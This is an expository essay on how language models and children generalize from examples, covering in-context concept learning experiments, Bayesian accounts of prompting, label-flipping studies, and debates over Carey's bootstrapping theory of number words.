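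Other models of o1-mini's generation did worse. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the examples, and the small Llama-3-8B sometimes accepted almost every number. Bazigaran and Sohn called for tests of newer models, and Wu and colleagues have since given 50 models, the newest from April 2026, a set of 258 experiments that includes the number game. Across all the text experiments, the best model accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93 per cent when one half of the people's answers were used to predict the other half's. Larger models matched people more closely. But these figures cover everything from moral judgment to causal reasoning, so they reveal little about which number concepts the newer models prefer.

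Models can resemble people more closely on other tasks. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses an experiment in which people learn an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", for coloured shapes. The word might mean "blue", or "blue or small, but not both", or "the same shape as a yellow object". Participants label a few shapes at a time and then see the right answers. Language models predicted the course of human learning at least as well as the best Bayesian models, which have logical operations such as "and" and "not" built in. The language models also seemed to infer different rules from those the Bayesian models inferred. So a model can generalize much as people do without calculating posteriors over logical formulas, or at least not over the formulas psychologists have written down.

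### Simplicity and the invented word "bnik"

The most natural prior favors simple concepts. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested whether language models have this preference by inventing a number word, "bnik". In their prompts, for instance, Alice doesn't have bnik of the apples if she has 3 out of 10, but does if she has 10 out of 15. Both "more than half" and "more than 5" fit these examples, but if Alice has 10 out of 20, she has bnik of the apples only under the second meaning.

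The actual prompts had 20 examples, ten labelled yes and ten labelled no, followed by a new case. The researchers measured a concept's complexity by counting the operators in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" has one operator, a comparison. "Less than half" has two, because it also multiplies the total by a half. "Between 5 and 10" has three, namely two comparisons and an "and". They tested 18 concepts at each level from one to five operators, with 1,000 prompts per concept. The right answer was yes half the time, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

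The four models, all now old, became less accurate as the formulas grew longer. Qwen2-72B, the largest, fell from 90 per cent at the first level to 74 per cent at the fifth, and Gemma 2-9B fell from 83 to 66 per cent. Complexity and average accuracy were strongly correlated for every model (between −0.85 and −0.96), but each correlation rests on only five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.065).

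Before testing, Wang and colleagues discarded the longer of any two concepts that differed in fewer than three cases. For example, if there are 100 apples, Alice can have any number from 0 to 100, and "more than 5" differs from "more than 5 but not 7" in only one of these 101 cases. A model that had learned only the simpler concept would score about 99 per cent on a test of the longer one, and this score would wrongly count as evidence that it had learned a complex concept.

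This made the accuracies easier to interpret, but it also removed the concepts most like "powers of two except 32", so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would ignore a small exception. Falling accuracy also doesn't prove that the models preferred simple concepts. A model with that preference would do badly on complex concepts, because it would often settle on a simpler one that fits the examples. But a model could also find the right concept and then misapply it, which is more likely with longer formulas.

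*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested the preference more directly by training small networks on sequences of symbols. In half of the sequences, each symbol depended only on the one before it, and in the rest it depended on the previous three. A rule based on three symbols can also fit any of the simpler sequences, by ignoring two of the symbols. The trained networks still predicted new simple sequences from the last symbol alone, and used the last three when the sequence required it.

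The researchers had given the two kinds equal shares of the training data, so the network had no reason to expect the simple kind more often. Their explanation resembles the size principle. Rules about three symbols can produce many more patterns, so each pattern gets a smaller share of the probability. A simple sequence is therefore likelier under the simple kind of rule, in the same way that 16 is likelier under "powers of two" than under "even numbers". A learner can thus prefer simple concepts because of the likelihood, even if its prior treats simple and complex concepts alike. (Whether in-context learning in general works like Bayesian inference is a larger question.)

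Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 strings of binary digits with labels that fitted either of two rules. One rule copies the first digit, and the other takes the majority of three later digits. GPT-4 consistently followed the simpler rule. This is only one pair of rules, but it suggests that the preference isn't limited to small networks trained for the purpose.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a formula depends on which operators are available. The formulas for "bnik" can use comparisons, multiplication, "and" and "or", but not a remainder operator. "An even number of apples" would need about a hundred operators, because the formula has to handle each number separately. A remainder operator would shorten the formula to "the remainder after dividing by 2 is 0". This is a version of Goodman's point about "green" and "grue".

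Wang's thesis extending the "bnik" study, *Complexity of In-Context Concept Learning in Language Models* (2025), reports a case where formula length did not correctly predict how well a model learned a concept. "More than half" and "less than half" have equally long formulas, and so do the matching pairs for other fractions. But the open model K2-65B generally learned "more than" better than "less than" at each of the five training stages Wang examined. People are also slower and less accurate with "less than".

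Some linguists think that people treat "less than" as "not more than", which adds an operation. Wang notes that removing the "less than" operator would make the formulas match the result. But it would also change the complexity of many other concepts and require rerunning the main experiment. If researchers can choose the operators after seeing which concepts are hard, the claim that models prefer simple concepts becomes difficult to test.

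The right operators are also hard to infer from behaviour. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) cites simulations in which artificial learners used a known set of logical operators, and Carcassi and Szymanik tried to recover that set from the learners' answers. They succeeded in well under one per cent of the simulated experiments. They also found that neural networks tend to need more effort to learn logically complex categories, but that the strength of this relation depends on the operators allowed. Models therefore probably find simple concepts easier under several reasonable measures of simplicity, but this doesn't pick out a single prior.

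### The smallest set of examples that will do

A teacher who knows the learner's prior can convey a concept with very few examples. Suppose a learner always chooses the first concept on its list that fits the examples, and the list begins with "odd numbers", "even numbers" and "powers of two". To teach "powers of two", the teacher only has to rule out the two concepts before it. Labeling 2 "yes" rules out odd numbers, and labeling 6 "no" rules out even numbers. The teacher can ignore every concept further down the list, including all the versions with exceptions.

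The same two examples can mislead a learner with a different list. If "numbers below 5" comes before "powers of two" on the list, the learner will choose "numbers below 5", because 2 is below 5 and 6 isn't. The learner will then accept 3 and reject 16. A third example, "16: yes", would correct this, but the teacher would have to know it was needed.

Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, in *Think Big, Teach Small* (2021), applied this idea to GPT-3. Their concepts were short programs that turn one string of 0s and 1s into another, written in a language with only seven instructions. The researchers assumed a learner that always chooses the shortest program that fits the examples, and worked out the smallest set of examples that would teach each concept to that learner. For the eight concepts in their main experiment, each set had one to three examples.

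The simplest program prints the first character of its input. The ideal learner can learn it from one example, that 0 gives 0. "Copy the whole input" and "always print 0" also fit this example, but those programs are longer in this language. A person who doesn't know the language has no reason to prefer "print the first character". The researchers then added that 111001 and 110101 both give 1, which rules out copying the whole input and always printing 0, but not "print the last character". A further batch included 100110, which also gives 1 and so rules out printing the last character.

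Jaimovitch-López and colleagues tested the largest version of GPT-3 on 300 concepts. It got 18 per cent of the test cases right with the smallest sets of examples, 31 per cent with two more examples and 43 per cent with five more. Accuracy rose from 37 to 75 per cent for the shortest programs and from 10 to 22 per cent for the longest. Thirty human volunteers, who tried only eight concepts, also needed more than the smallest sets, and on average they did worse than the largest GPT-3. The researchers conclude that neither people nor the models tested fully share the preferences built into the programming language.

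That is very likely right, since neither people nor GPT-3 had any experience of the language. But GPT-3 may sometimes have found the right rule and applied it badly, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the gap comes from the difference in priors. A current model would probably score much higher with the same examples, though that alone wouldn't mean its prior was the same as the teacher's.

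Someone writing a prompt doesn't have the model's list of hypotheses, so they can't calculate the smallest set of examples that will work. They can still think of likely rival hypotheses and choose examples that exclude them. For the opening prompt, it would be better to add "41: yes" than "25: yes", because "41: yes" excludes "whole numbers from 15 to 39" and "25: yes" doesn't. Neither excludes "odd up to 50, and even from there on", but the writer can reasonably rely on the model's prior to make that hypothesis unlikely.

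## What a child must bring to learn number from counting

Children face a similar problem when they learn what number words mean. The number words a two-year-old hears are mostly "one", "two" and "three", yet within a few years the child knows that numbers never end. Psychologists have learned a good deal about the steps in between, but they still disagree about how much of this knowledge comes from the examples and how much the child must bring.

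### Asking a child for four pennies

Researchers often use a test called "give me N". An experimenter puts a pile of pennies or toys in front of a child and asks for one, then for two, three or five. In the early 1990s the psychologist Karen Wynn showed that children learn the meanings of number words in regular stages.

*Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) describes the stages in which children learn what number words mean. Young two-year-olds in the United States can recite the list of number words and touch things one by one as they recite. But if the experimenter asks for two pennies, or five, they grab a handful, which always has more than one penny and is no bigger for "five" than for "two". Carey calls these children one-knowers, because "one" is the only number word they understand. Six to nine months later they become two-knowers, who can hand over two pennies but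 still grab a handful for anything larger. Some months after that they become three-knowers, and some children also go through a four-knower stage.

Then, at about three and a half, children stop learning the words one at a time. They work out the cardinal principle, which is that the last word in a correct count is the number of things counted. From then on they can give any number they can count to.

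Suppose an experimenter asks a child for four pennies, gets six, and asks the child to count them and correct the mistake. A child who knows the principle takes some away, but a two-knower, who doesn't yet know it, nearly always adds more, even after counting aloud to six.

A child might pass the test without having a concept of number. Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008), in *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, point out that one can say "there are exactly two dogs" without mentioning a number: there is a dog, there is another dog, and every dog is one of those. A child could hand over two toy dogs by thinking this way. Understanding statements about numbers themselves, such as that for any number there is a larger one, would be better evidence of a concept of number.

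### Carey's bootstrapping account

According to Carey, infants have two ways of keeping track of quantity, and neither can represent exactly seven. One is approximate. Infants of about seven months can tell 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12. The other uses a separate mental symbol for each object and can track at most three objects. In one experiment, infants aged 10 to 14 months watched objects go into a box they could reach into but not see into. If three objects went in, the infants reached for exactly three. If four went in and they had taken out only one, they didn't keep reaching for the rest.

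Children also learn the list of number words, which at first means no more to them than "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". Carey thinks they learn "one", "two" and "three" separately from the list, much as they learn "a" and "some". (Chinese and Japanese don't distinguish singular from plural nouns, and children who speak them become one-knowers several months later than English-speaking children.) Eventually the child notices that going one word further along the list goes with adding one more thing to a set, and draws a general conclusion:

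```
If a number word refers to sets of n things,
the next word on the list refers to sets of n + 1 things.
```

"Five" now means one more than four, which is one more than three. Carey calls the process bootstrapping, because the child ends up with concepts that neither of the infant systems could express.

### Two children who make the same inference

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, object that this inference doesn't lead to the natural numbers, which continue without end. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan. Both can recite the number words up to "nine", know what "one", "two" and "three" mean, and have drawn Carey's conclusion. Fran then learns the rest of the usual list. Jan's parent instead teaches her that "none" comes after "nine" and that the list then starts again.

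| Cookies on the plate | Fran's answer | Jan's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | nine | nine |
| 10 | ten | none |
| 11 | eleven | one |
| 21 | twenty-one | one |

Jan always follows the rule she inferred, going to the next word on her list whenever someone adds a cookie. But she has only ten number words, and they repeat in a cycle, like the hours on a clock. Since the twins made the same inference, something else must explain why only Fran ends up with the natural numbers.

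Nobody teaches children Jan's list, but Rips and colleagues argue that Fran succeeds because the English number words already have the same structure as the numbers. She can use the inference to go to the next word only if she already knows what that word is. Someone who has mastered the system can supply the next numeral after any other, such as 905 after 904. Three-year-olds can't do this because they have only memorized a short list, and the inference can give meanings only to the words on it.

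The story resembles Goodman's puzzle about "grue", but Rips and colleagues think the difficulty is different. A person deciding between "green" and "grue" has two definite hypotheses to choose from. When Fran and Jan make their inference, neither has heard of "ten" or "none" as a number word, so they aren't choosing between two ways of continuing. Their conclusion is correct, but it has no definite meaning beyond "nine".

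### The axioms that rule out a loop

Rips and colleagues name three conditions that would rule out Jan's system. They come from the mathematician Richard Dedekind's work of 1888, and Giuseppe Peano published similar axioms a year later. With zero as the first number, and assuming that every number has exactly one next number, the conditions are:

1. Zero is not the next number after any number.
2. Two different numbers never have the same next number.
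3. There are no numbers except zero and those that can be reached from it by repeatedly going to the next number.

Jan's system breaks the first condition, because "none" comes after "nine". A list that ran up to "nineteen" and then went back to "ten" would satisfy the first condition but break the second, because "ten" would come after both "nine" and "nineteen". The third condition rules out extra numbers cut off from the rest, such as a pair that follow only each other.

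The third condition is the hardest to state precisely. Mathematicians usually state it as the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and the property always passes from a number to the next one, then every number has it. But first-order logic, the standard logical language, can't express this for all properties at once. It needs a separate axiom for each property that a formula can express, and even infinitely many such axioms don't rule out unintended numbers.

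We can see why by adding a name, c, to the language, along with the axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", and so on without end. Any finite selection of these axioms is true of any large enough ordinary number. According to the compactness theorem, a set of first-order axioms can all be true together if every finite selection from it can be. So there is a structure that satisfies all the first-order axioms of arithmetic and also contains a number greater than every ordinary number, which nobody could reach by counting.

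Second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties at once, rules out these extra numbers, and Rips and colleagues include second-order induction in their definition of the natural numbers. They think children must represent something equivalent to that definition, though not necessarily in words. In their view, a child who does so already has the natural numbers and no longer needs Carey's inference.

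### Whether "two" means exactly two

Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, reply that the story of the twins depends on a loose description of what they know. In the story, the twins learn that "two" refers to a property of collections containing two objects. One such property is that of containing 2 or 12 or 22 objects. If "two" might mean that, it isn't surprising that Jan's numbers repeat in a cycle. But children learn that "two" refers to two, and then that each number word refers to exactly one more than the word before.

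Margolis and Laurence also deny that a child has to represent the axioms. People can think about water without knowing that it is H2O. They add that conditions on the list of words wouldn't be enough anyway, because a child might know the whole English list, with no loop in it, and still believe that "eleven" means the same as "one".

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008), in *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, answer with a new loop that starts after "nine". In their example, Jan learns "one" to "nine" with their ordinary meanings, which never change. Her parent then teaches her that "ten" comes after both "nine" and "nineteen", so "ten" refers to 10, 20, 30 and so on, and "eleven" to 11, 21, 31 and so on. They maintain that this fits even the stricter version of the inference, because "ten" refers to one more than nine and also to one more than nineteen.

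It really fits only if one number word can refer to several sizes. If Jan assumes that each word refers to only one size, "ten" can't refer to both 10 and 20, and she has a reason to reject her parent's list. Children may well assume this, but the assumption isn't part of the inference, and they do learn names that repeat, such as the days of the week. The assumption also wouldn't give them all the natural numbers, because a child could believe that every number word refers to exactly one more than the word before and that there is a last number word.

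The musical scale shows how little the inference establishes. Suppose a boy who has learned the notes C, D, E and F on the piano concludes that each new letter names the next white key. He is right, but he can't tell from this whether the letters eventually start again, as they do after B, or continue without repeating, as numbers do.

Some children come to think on their own that numbers loop. Rips and colleagues quote an interview with a six-year-old, D.S., who thought that numbers went up to "million and ninety-nine" and then back to zero. When the interviewer suggested a million one hundred, D.S. wished there were such a number but said there wasn't.

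### Carey's answer on Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Georges Rey objected in 2014 that Carey had never dealt with Goodman's riddle, which here is the problem of why the child doesn't conclude that "five" is the last word in a loop of six. Carey replies in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* that the child's inference isn't justified, and that a psychologist only has to explain why the child makes this inference and not another. Carey's explanation is that children line up two orderings they already know, the order of the words and the order of small sets by size, rather than search through every possible meaning. These orderings leave few options.

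Her main example is Alex, a grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained for over 30 years. Alex learned to use "three" and "four" for sets of objects, then "two" and "five", then "one" and "six". He also learned to name the plastic numerals from 1 to 6. Pepperberg then taught him names for the numerals 7 and 8, and that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 smaller than 8. Nobody had shown him a set of seven or eight things with its name, but the first time he saw seven objects and was asked how many there were, he gave his word for seven. In a later test, he correctly picked out the set of seven or eight from three sets of coloured blocks 11 times out of 12.

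From what Alex had been told, 7 could have meant any size above six. He took it to mean one more than six, presumably because the number words he already knew went up by one. This is good evidence, though from only one parrot, that an animal can extend such a series without anyone correcting it on the new cases. The result doesn't bear directly on loops, because Alex had learned that 8 was bigger than all the other numerals.

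Carey also says that the child's inference covers only the words on the child's own list, perhaps ten of them. The general idea of a whole number comes later, through further steps. This answers much of the 2006 objection, but only by claiming less for the inference. Fran and Jan don't know what comes after "nine", but this version of the theory doesn't require them to.

### A learner that writes programs

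Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, set out to show that bootstrapping can work without assuming the natural numbers. They built a computer model of a child in which each hypothesis is a short program. The program takes a set of things and returns a number word, or no answer. The model puts programs together from 15 basic operations:

- three tests of whether a set has exactly one, two or three members
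- four operations on sets, including picking out one member and taking one set away from another
- "and", "or", "not" and "if"
- three operations on the memorized list of words, which find the next word, find the previous word and check whether two words are the same
- recursion, which lets a program run itself again on another set

A two-knower's program answers "one" for a set of one, "two" for a set of two, and otherwise gives no answer. The program of a child who knows the cardinal principle is about as short:

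```
To name the size of a set:
  if it has exactly one member, answer "one"
  otherwise, remove one member,
    name the size of the set that is left,
    and answer with the next word on the list
```

Given three cats, this program removes one at a time until one is left. It names that set "one", then moves along the list once for each cat it removed, through "two" to "three". The same few lines work for any set, as long as the list has enough words.

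The model selects among programs by Bayes' rule. Its prior favours short programs that reuse the same parts, and it penalises recursion further. The researchers generated the examples by pairing number words with sets of matching size, then replaced a quarter of the words with random ones to imitate misunderstandings. They took the word frequencies from recorded speech to children aged 20 to 40 months. *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning* (Riley, Savelson and Singh, 2023), a later study of the model, gives these frequencies as 68 per cent for "one", 14 per cent for "two", 6 per cent for "three" and about 12 per cent for "four" to "ten" together.

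With few examples, the most probable program was a one-knower's. As examples accumulated, it became a two-knower's, then a three-knower's, and then the model jumped to the counting program. This order follows from the frequencies of the number words and the prior, because a program that handles only "one" is simple and already explains most of what the child hears.

A rough calculation shows why the jump comes late and all at once. When someone says "six" about six things, the counting program gives that word a probability of 0.775. A three-knower's program returns no word for six things, so it gives each of the ten words a probability of 0.1. Each correct use of a larger number word therefore favours the counting program by a factor of nearly 8. About a dozen correct uses outweigh the penalty for recursion, which was a factor of about 70 billion in the main simulation. Only one number word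 in eight is larger than three, and some of those are wrong, so the model needs more than a hundred examples before it switches to the counting program and gets "four" to "ten" all together.

The researchers chose the size of the penalty, so the model can't explain why children make the jump after "three" or "four". With no penalty, the model jumped almost as soon as it had learned "one". But a wide range of penalties produced the stages in the right order, and no setting led the model to select any of the stranger programs.

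### Two kinds of loop

The model's operations can also express looping systems. A program that starts again after "five" is like the counting program but must also check whether the previous word was "five". This extra check makes it longer and so lowers its prior, and the program gives wrong answers for sets of more than five. When Piantadosi and colleagues gave the model examples from a system that did start again after "five", it learned the loop. With ordinary examples, it learns the system without a loop, even for set sizes it has never seen.

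The preference depends on which operations the model includes. Piantadosi and colleagues left out an operation for remainders because they saw no independent reason to think young children can compute them. They accept that contrary evidence would substantially change the model's predictions. A loop of ten numbers seems simpler to Rips and colleagues than an endless series. Both judgments are reasonable, and the examples can't show which is right.

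The simulation also has a different loop from the original story. Jan's parent changed the list of words itself, whereas the model always has an ordinary list and the loop is in how it matches the words to sets. If the model's list went from "nine" to "none" and then back to "one", the counting program would follow the list round and call eleven cookies "one", as Jan does.

Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't explain how children learn that the next number word is always a new one. They suggest that the same kind of inference would work, since it would be surprising for a list to repeat a word after fifty new ones. But the names of the months repeat after twelve. A child who expects the number list to keep going without repeating must have some reason, perhaps the regular way English builds larger number words.

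### Whether the operations contain the answer

Critics suspect that the model succeeds because its designers gave it the right parts. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that none of the 15 operations turns the meaning of one number word into the meaning of the next. The model has to construct that relation, and it could have constructed many others. They add that it's hard to imagine any computational system in which nobody could find the natural numbers, since even "next", "next of next" and so on form an endless series. Riley and colleagues are less convinced, because the model seems to presuppose the idea of one less, which it uses whenever it removes a member from a set.

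Riley and colleagues tested which operations matter by adding and removing them. Without the tests for two and three, the model still found the counting program, but went straight to it from the one-knower stage. When they added a test for exactly four, the model also became a four-knower. Without the test for one, it never found the counting program, which seems reasonable because the program needs a condition for stopping. But they ran 50,000 steps of search, compared with a million in the original study, so some of the failures may have occurred only because the search was too short.

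Their results make the children's stages look less like a natural consequence of statistics. Of the sets of operations they tried, only the original and the one with an extra test for four produced all the stages seen in children. The model also easily learned a system with one word for pairs and another for every other size, which doesn't occur in any language they know of. To explain why children never have such a system, the theory would need further limits on which operations children can use.

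Carey objects that the model had only about 11,000 programs to consider because someone had picked out the 15 relevant operations in advance. Children know many other things about quantity, and nobody tells them which to leave out. Knowing what "one" means also plays no part in how the model learns to count, whereas in Carey's account children learn by comparing the count list with the number words they already understand. The two theories could therefore differ about a child who heard only "one", "two" and "three" used for sets. The model predicts that this child would remain a three-knower, because the three-knower's program would fit everything the child had heard. Carey's theory might predict that the child would learn to count anyway. It would be unethical to keep larger numbers from a child to test this, but an experimenter could give some children extra examples of them.

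This reflects an older argument about whether anyone can learn a truly new concept. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis about it, and that a learner can test only hypotheses it can already express. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that the learner must have the parts from the start, and hold that new concepts are new combinations of them. Carey denies that all learning is hypothesis testing. A child who memorizes the number list isn't testing a hypothesis, but gains a new symbol, "seven", with a place in an order. When the child matches the list to the sizes of sets, "seven" acquires a meaning that the child never defined in terms of older concepts.

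Carey cites a study by Livingstone and colleagues (2009) as evidence that animals readily match one ordering to another. Four young macaques learned on some days to choose the larger of two groups of dots, and on others to choose the later of two symbols from an arbitrary list of 21. Larger groups and later symbols earned more to drink. When the monkeys first had to choose between a group of dots and a symbol, they picked the one that earned more, with no further training. But they had learned to connect both orderings with amounts of drink, which must have made the orderings easier to match. Unlike children learning number words, they also didn't have to work out what a new symbol meant.

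### When children extend "one more" to all numbers

If the inference gave children the natural numbers, they should realize soon after learning to count that numbers never end. They seem to realize it later, after a delay that Rips and colleagues put at two or three years, citing 1991 research by Hartnett. Carey estimates a shorter delay. She says children connect the number words with approximate sizes about six months after learning the cardinal principle, and shortly afterward conclude that there is no highest number.

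Children's estimates also suggest that their knowledge is limited. For a while after learning to count, they may use the same word, such as "five", for sets of six, eight and ten when estimating. They understand the counting procedure but don't yet have a clear idea of how large a number each word refers to.

The list of number words can't be much help at this age either. Grinstead and colleagues, whose work Rips and colleagues discuss, argued that a child has to get past "one thousand" before anything in the English list shows that it could go on for ever. Children might find out earlier from written numerals, which follow a simpler pattern, or from an adult. But D.S. had heard that numbers "go on and on" and took this to mean that they start again.

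Rips and colleagues argue that Carey's inference isn't enough by itself to give children the natural numbers, and the delay is evidence for this. The inference may still help, since children who understand how ten words relate to ten sizes at least have a pattern to extend.

### What the learner must already have

In Carey's theory, children start with approximate quantities, symbols for up to three or four separate objects, and the grammar of words like "a" and "some". They must also be able to memorize an ordered list, see that two orderings are alike, and tell that a set of three has one more member than a set of two. Rey thought that this last ability required already having the successor function, which takes each whole number to the next. Carey replied that the ability covers only very small sets, whereas the successor function has no upper limit.

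Margolis and Laurence argue that the child needs exact representations of small numbers, because approximate sizes can't capture a difference of exactly one. They speculate that children are born with a small network that represents these numbers. Any single object would turn on a unit for "one". Any two objects would turn on a unit for "two", which would turn off the unit for "one", and so on up to three or four.

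The learner in the 2012 model needs its 15 operations, a memorized list of number words and a preference for short programs. Piantadosi and colleagues claim only that children have the operations by the time they start learning number words, not that the operations are innate.

Rips and colleagues think the learner needs a structure with a first number, a next number after each one, no loops and nothing extra. They doubt that children can get this structure from collections of objects, and suggest that children build it directly, as a general scheme for how numbers work. They also think psychologists have been too quick to dismiss the possibility that it is innate. Leslie and colleagues proposed in 2007 that children are born with a symbol for one and a rule that produces each further number from the last. Counting would then teach them only the names of numbers they could already represent.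 The usual objection is that such a child shouldn't need six months or more to learn "two" after learning "one". Rips and colleagues reply that the child may have the numbers and still have trouble applying them to sets of objects.

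## Whether examples in a prompt teach a concept or select one

Researchers disagree about whether the examples in a prompt can teach a language model a new concept or only select one it already has. They have proposed three main accounts of in-context learning, which *To What Extent Can In-Context Learning Solve Unseen Tasks?* (Shinto, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) calls task selection, task composition and meta-learning.

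In task selection, the examples pick out a task that the model learned in pretraining, such as telling odd numbers from even ones. In task composition, the model combines tasks it has learned. To identify numbers whose digits add up to an even number, for example, it might add the digits and then check whether the sum is even. In meta-learning, pretraining has given the model a general method of learning from examples, which it can apply to a mapping it has not seen before.

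*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) defines the three accounts by which tasks a model can reliably identify from a prompt. In the first, the model can identify only tasks seen in pretraining. The second adds chains of those tasks, in which one task's output is the next one's input. The third also adds some tasks that pretraining didn't contain. These definitions are clear enough but difficult to apply, because nobody has a list of the tasks in a large model's training text.

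### Inferring a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) presents the best-known version of the selection account. One of its example prompts consists of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish" as the next word. Its developers didn't train it on lists like this, but its training data included many biographies, which often give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word of a biography, a model has to infer the kind of document from the earlier words. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model makes the same kind of inference from a prompt.

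They use "concept" for whatever the model has to infer about the document. This is broader than a way of sorting or mapping cases, because it also covers things like topic and format. The probability of an output is then an average over all the concepts the model might be dealing with:

```
P(output | prompt) = the sum, over all concepts, of
                     P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)
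```

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the probability of "Polish" if a particular concept is the right one, and the second is the probability of that concept given the prompt. A Bayesian player of the number game averages over hypotheses in the same way. If the examples make one concept nearly certain, the others add almost nothing to the sum, and the model has in effect selected that concept. The model doesn't need to calculate the sum explicitly, because any model that predicts such documents perfectly will give the same probabilities.

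Suppose, to use invented figures, that each example is ten times as probable under the right concept as under its closest rival. Five examples would then favour the right concept by a factor of 100,000. But a prompt joins separate examples in ways that ordinary text rarely does, and these joins can mislead the model. For instance, "Mahatma Gandhi" might come straight after "German" in a prompt, but hardly ever would in a biography, where an occupation might follow instead. If each join favours the rival by a factor of four at most, the right concept still gains a factor of at least 2.5 with every example, or about 98 after five. If a join can favour the rival by a factor of twenty, even a very long prompt might not be enough for the model to identify the right concept.

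Xie and colleagues proved that the model's most probable answer becomes the right one as the number of examples grows, provided that the information in each example outweighs the effect of the joins. Longer examples help because they contain more information. The proof needs several assumptions:

- Each pretraining document has one hidden concept. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and produces a token at each step.
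- The language model has learned the probabilities of the pretraining text exactly.
- The examples in the prompt are independent, equally long and share one concept, which also occurs in pretraining.
- The mark that separates the examples, such as a new line, isn't much more likely under one concept than another.

Real text doesn't arise this way, and real models don't learn its probabilities exactly. Reizinger and colleagues showed that a model can come arbitrarily close to the right probabilities and still fail on long prompts. The assumption that the prompt's concept was in the pretraining text matters more here. Because of it, the theory explains how selection could work but can't establish that every prompt works by selection.

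Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. The networks could use examples of those five, and did better with more and longer examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. It also failed when the pretraining text had only one concept, presumably because training had never required the networks to infer which concept a text came from. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) reached a similar view in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proving that if pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, a limited number of examples is enough for in-context learning, mainly because the model only has to identify the task.

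It is doubtful that large models follow the formula. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes an argument that they don't, because their predictions apparently lack the martingale property. A Bayesian's predictions have this property, which means that the next example should not, on average, change the probability of "yes". Models might still select known concepts by a rougher method, so this is stronger evidence against the formula than against selection.

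### Prompts with random labels

If examples only help a model recognize a task, it may not matter much whether their labels are correct. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this on 26 datasets, with tasks that included judging the sentiment of a text, detecting hate speech and answering multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 examples. In one version the labels were correct, and in another each was chosen at random from the possible labels. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, and got answers from each in two ways.

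Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on text classification and 1.7 points on multiple-choice questions. Prompts with random labels still generally did better than prompts with no examples.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced the scores of most models tested by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words reduced scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly, which is the usual method.

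The Stanford AI Lab post explains these results with the theory of Xie and colleagues. The texts, the set of labels and the format are all evidence about the task, and random labels remove only the evidence from how texts and labels are paired. Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" look like a sentiment task even if half the labels are wrong, so the model can judge the next review as it learned to in pretraining.

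The opening prompt of 15, 39 and 35 is different because "yes" and "no" could go with any concept. With random labels, nothing in the prompt would suggest odd numbers. So the finding that labels hardly matter depends on familiar tasks that a model can recognize without them.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels also can't show whether a model is able to learn a mapping from examples, since they contain no mapping to learn. Later researchers therefore used labels that were consistent but unusual. For film reviews, the possibilities look like this:

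| Labels in the prompt | Good review | Bad review | Answers if the model only recognizes the task | Answers if the model follows the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | correct | correct |
| Random | either | either | correct | guesses |
| Flipped | negative | positive | the usual labels | flipped labels |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | guesses | foo and bar, as in the examples |

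Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared correct, random and meaningless labels on 16 text datasets. They call a model's ability to use random labels "task recognition" and its ability to pick up a new mapping from texts to labels "task learning". They used numbers, letters or symbols as the meaningless labels and randomly reassigned them for every prompt, because even "0" had a slight association with "negative".

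With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance after eight examples. With meaningless labels, small models did worse, but larger ones improved steadily with more examples. The largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B, an open model, needed only 16 examples to do as well with meaningless labels as with correct ones.

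Flipped labels are a harder test because the model has to go against the labels' ordinary meanings. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples of each label and scored their answers by the ordinary labels, so a model that followed flipped examples would do worse than chance. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with flipped ones. Reversing every answer would have given about 10 per cent. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, which suggests that the examples weakened the labels' usual meanings without replacing them.

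Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were better at learning meaningless labels but worse at learning familiar labels whose meanings had been flipped. With flipped labels, Google's PaLM models scored as low as 31 per cent, a sign that they were following the examples, whereas the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below chance. A model trained to be helpful might reasonably go by a label's usual meaning, because a user who labels an enthusiastic review "negative" may well have made a mistake.

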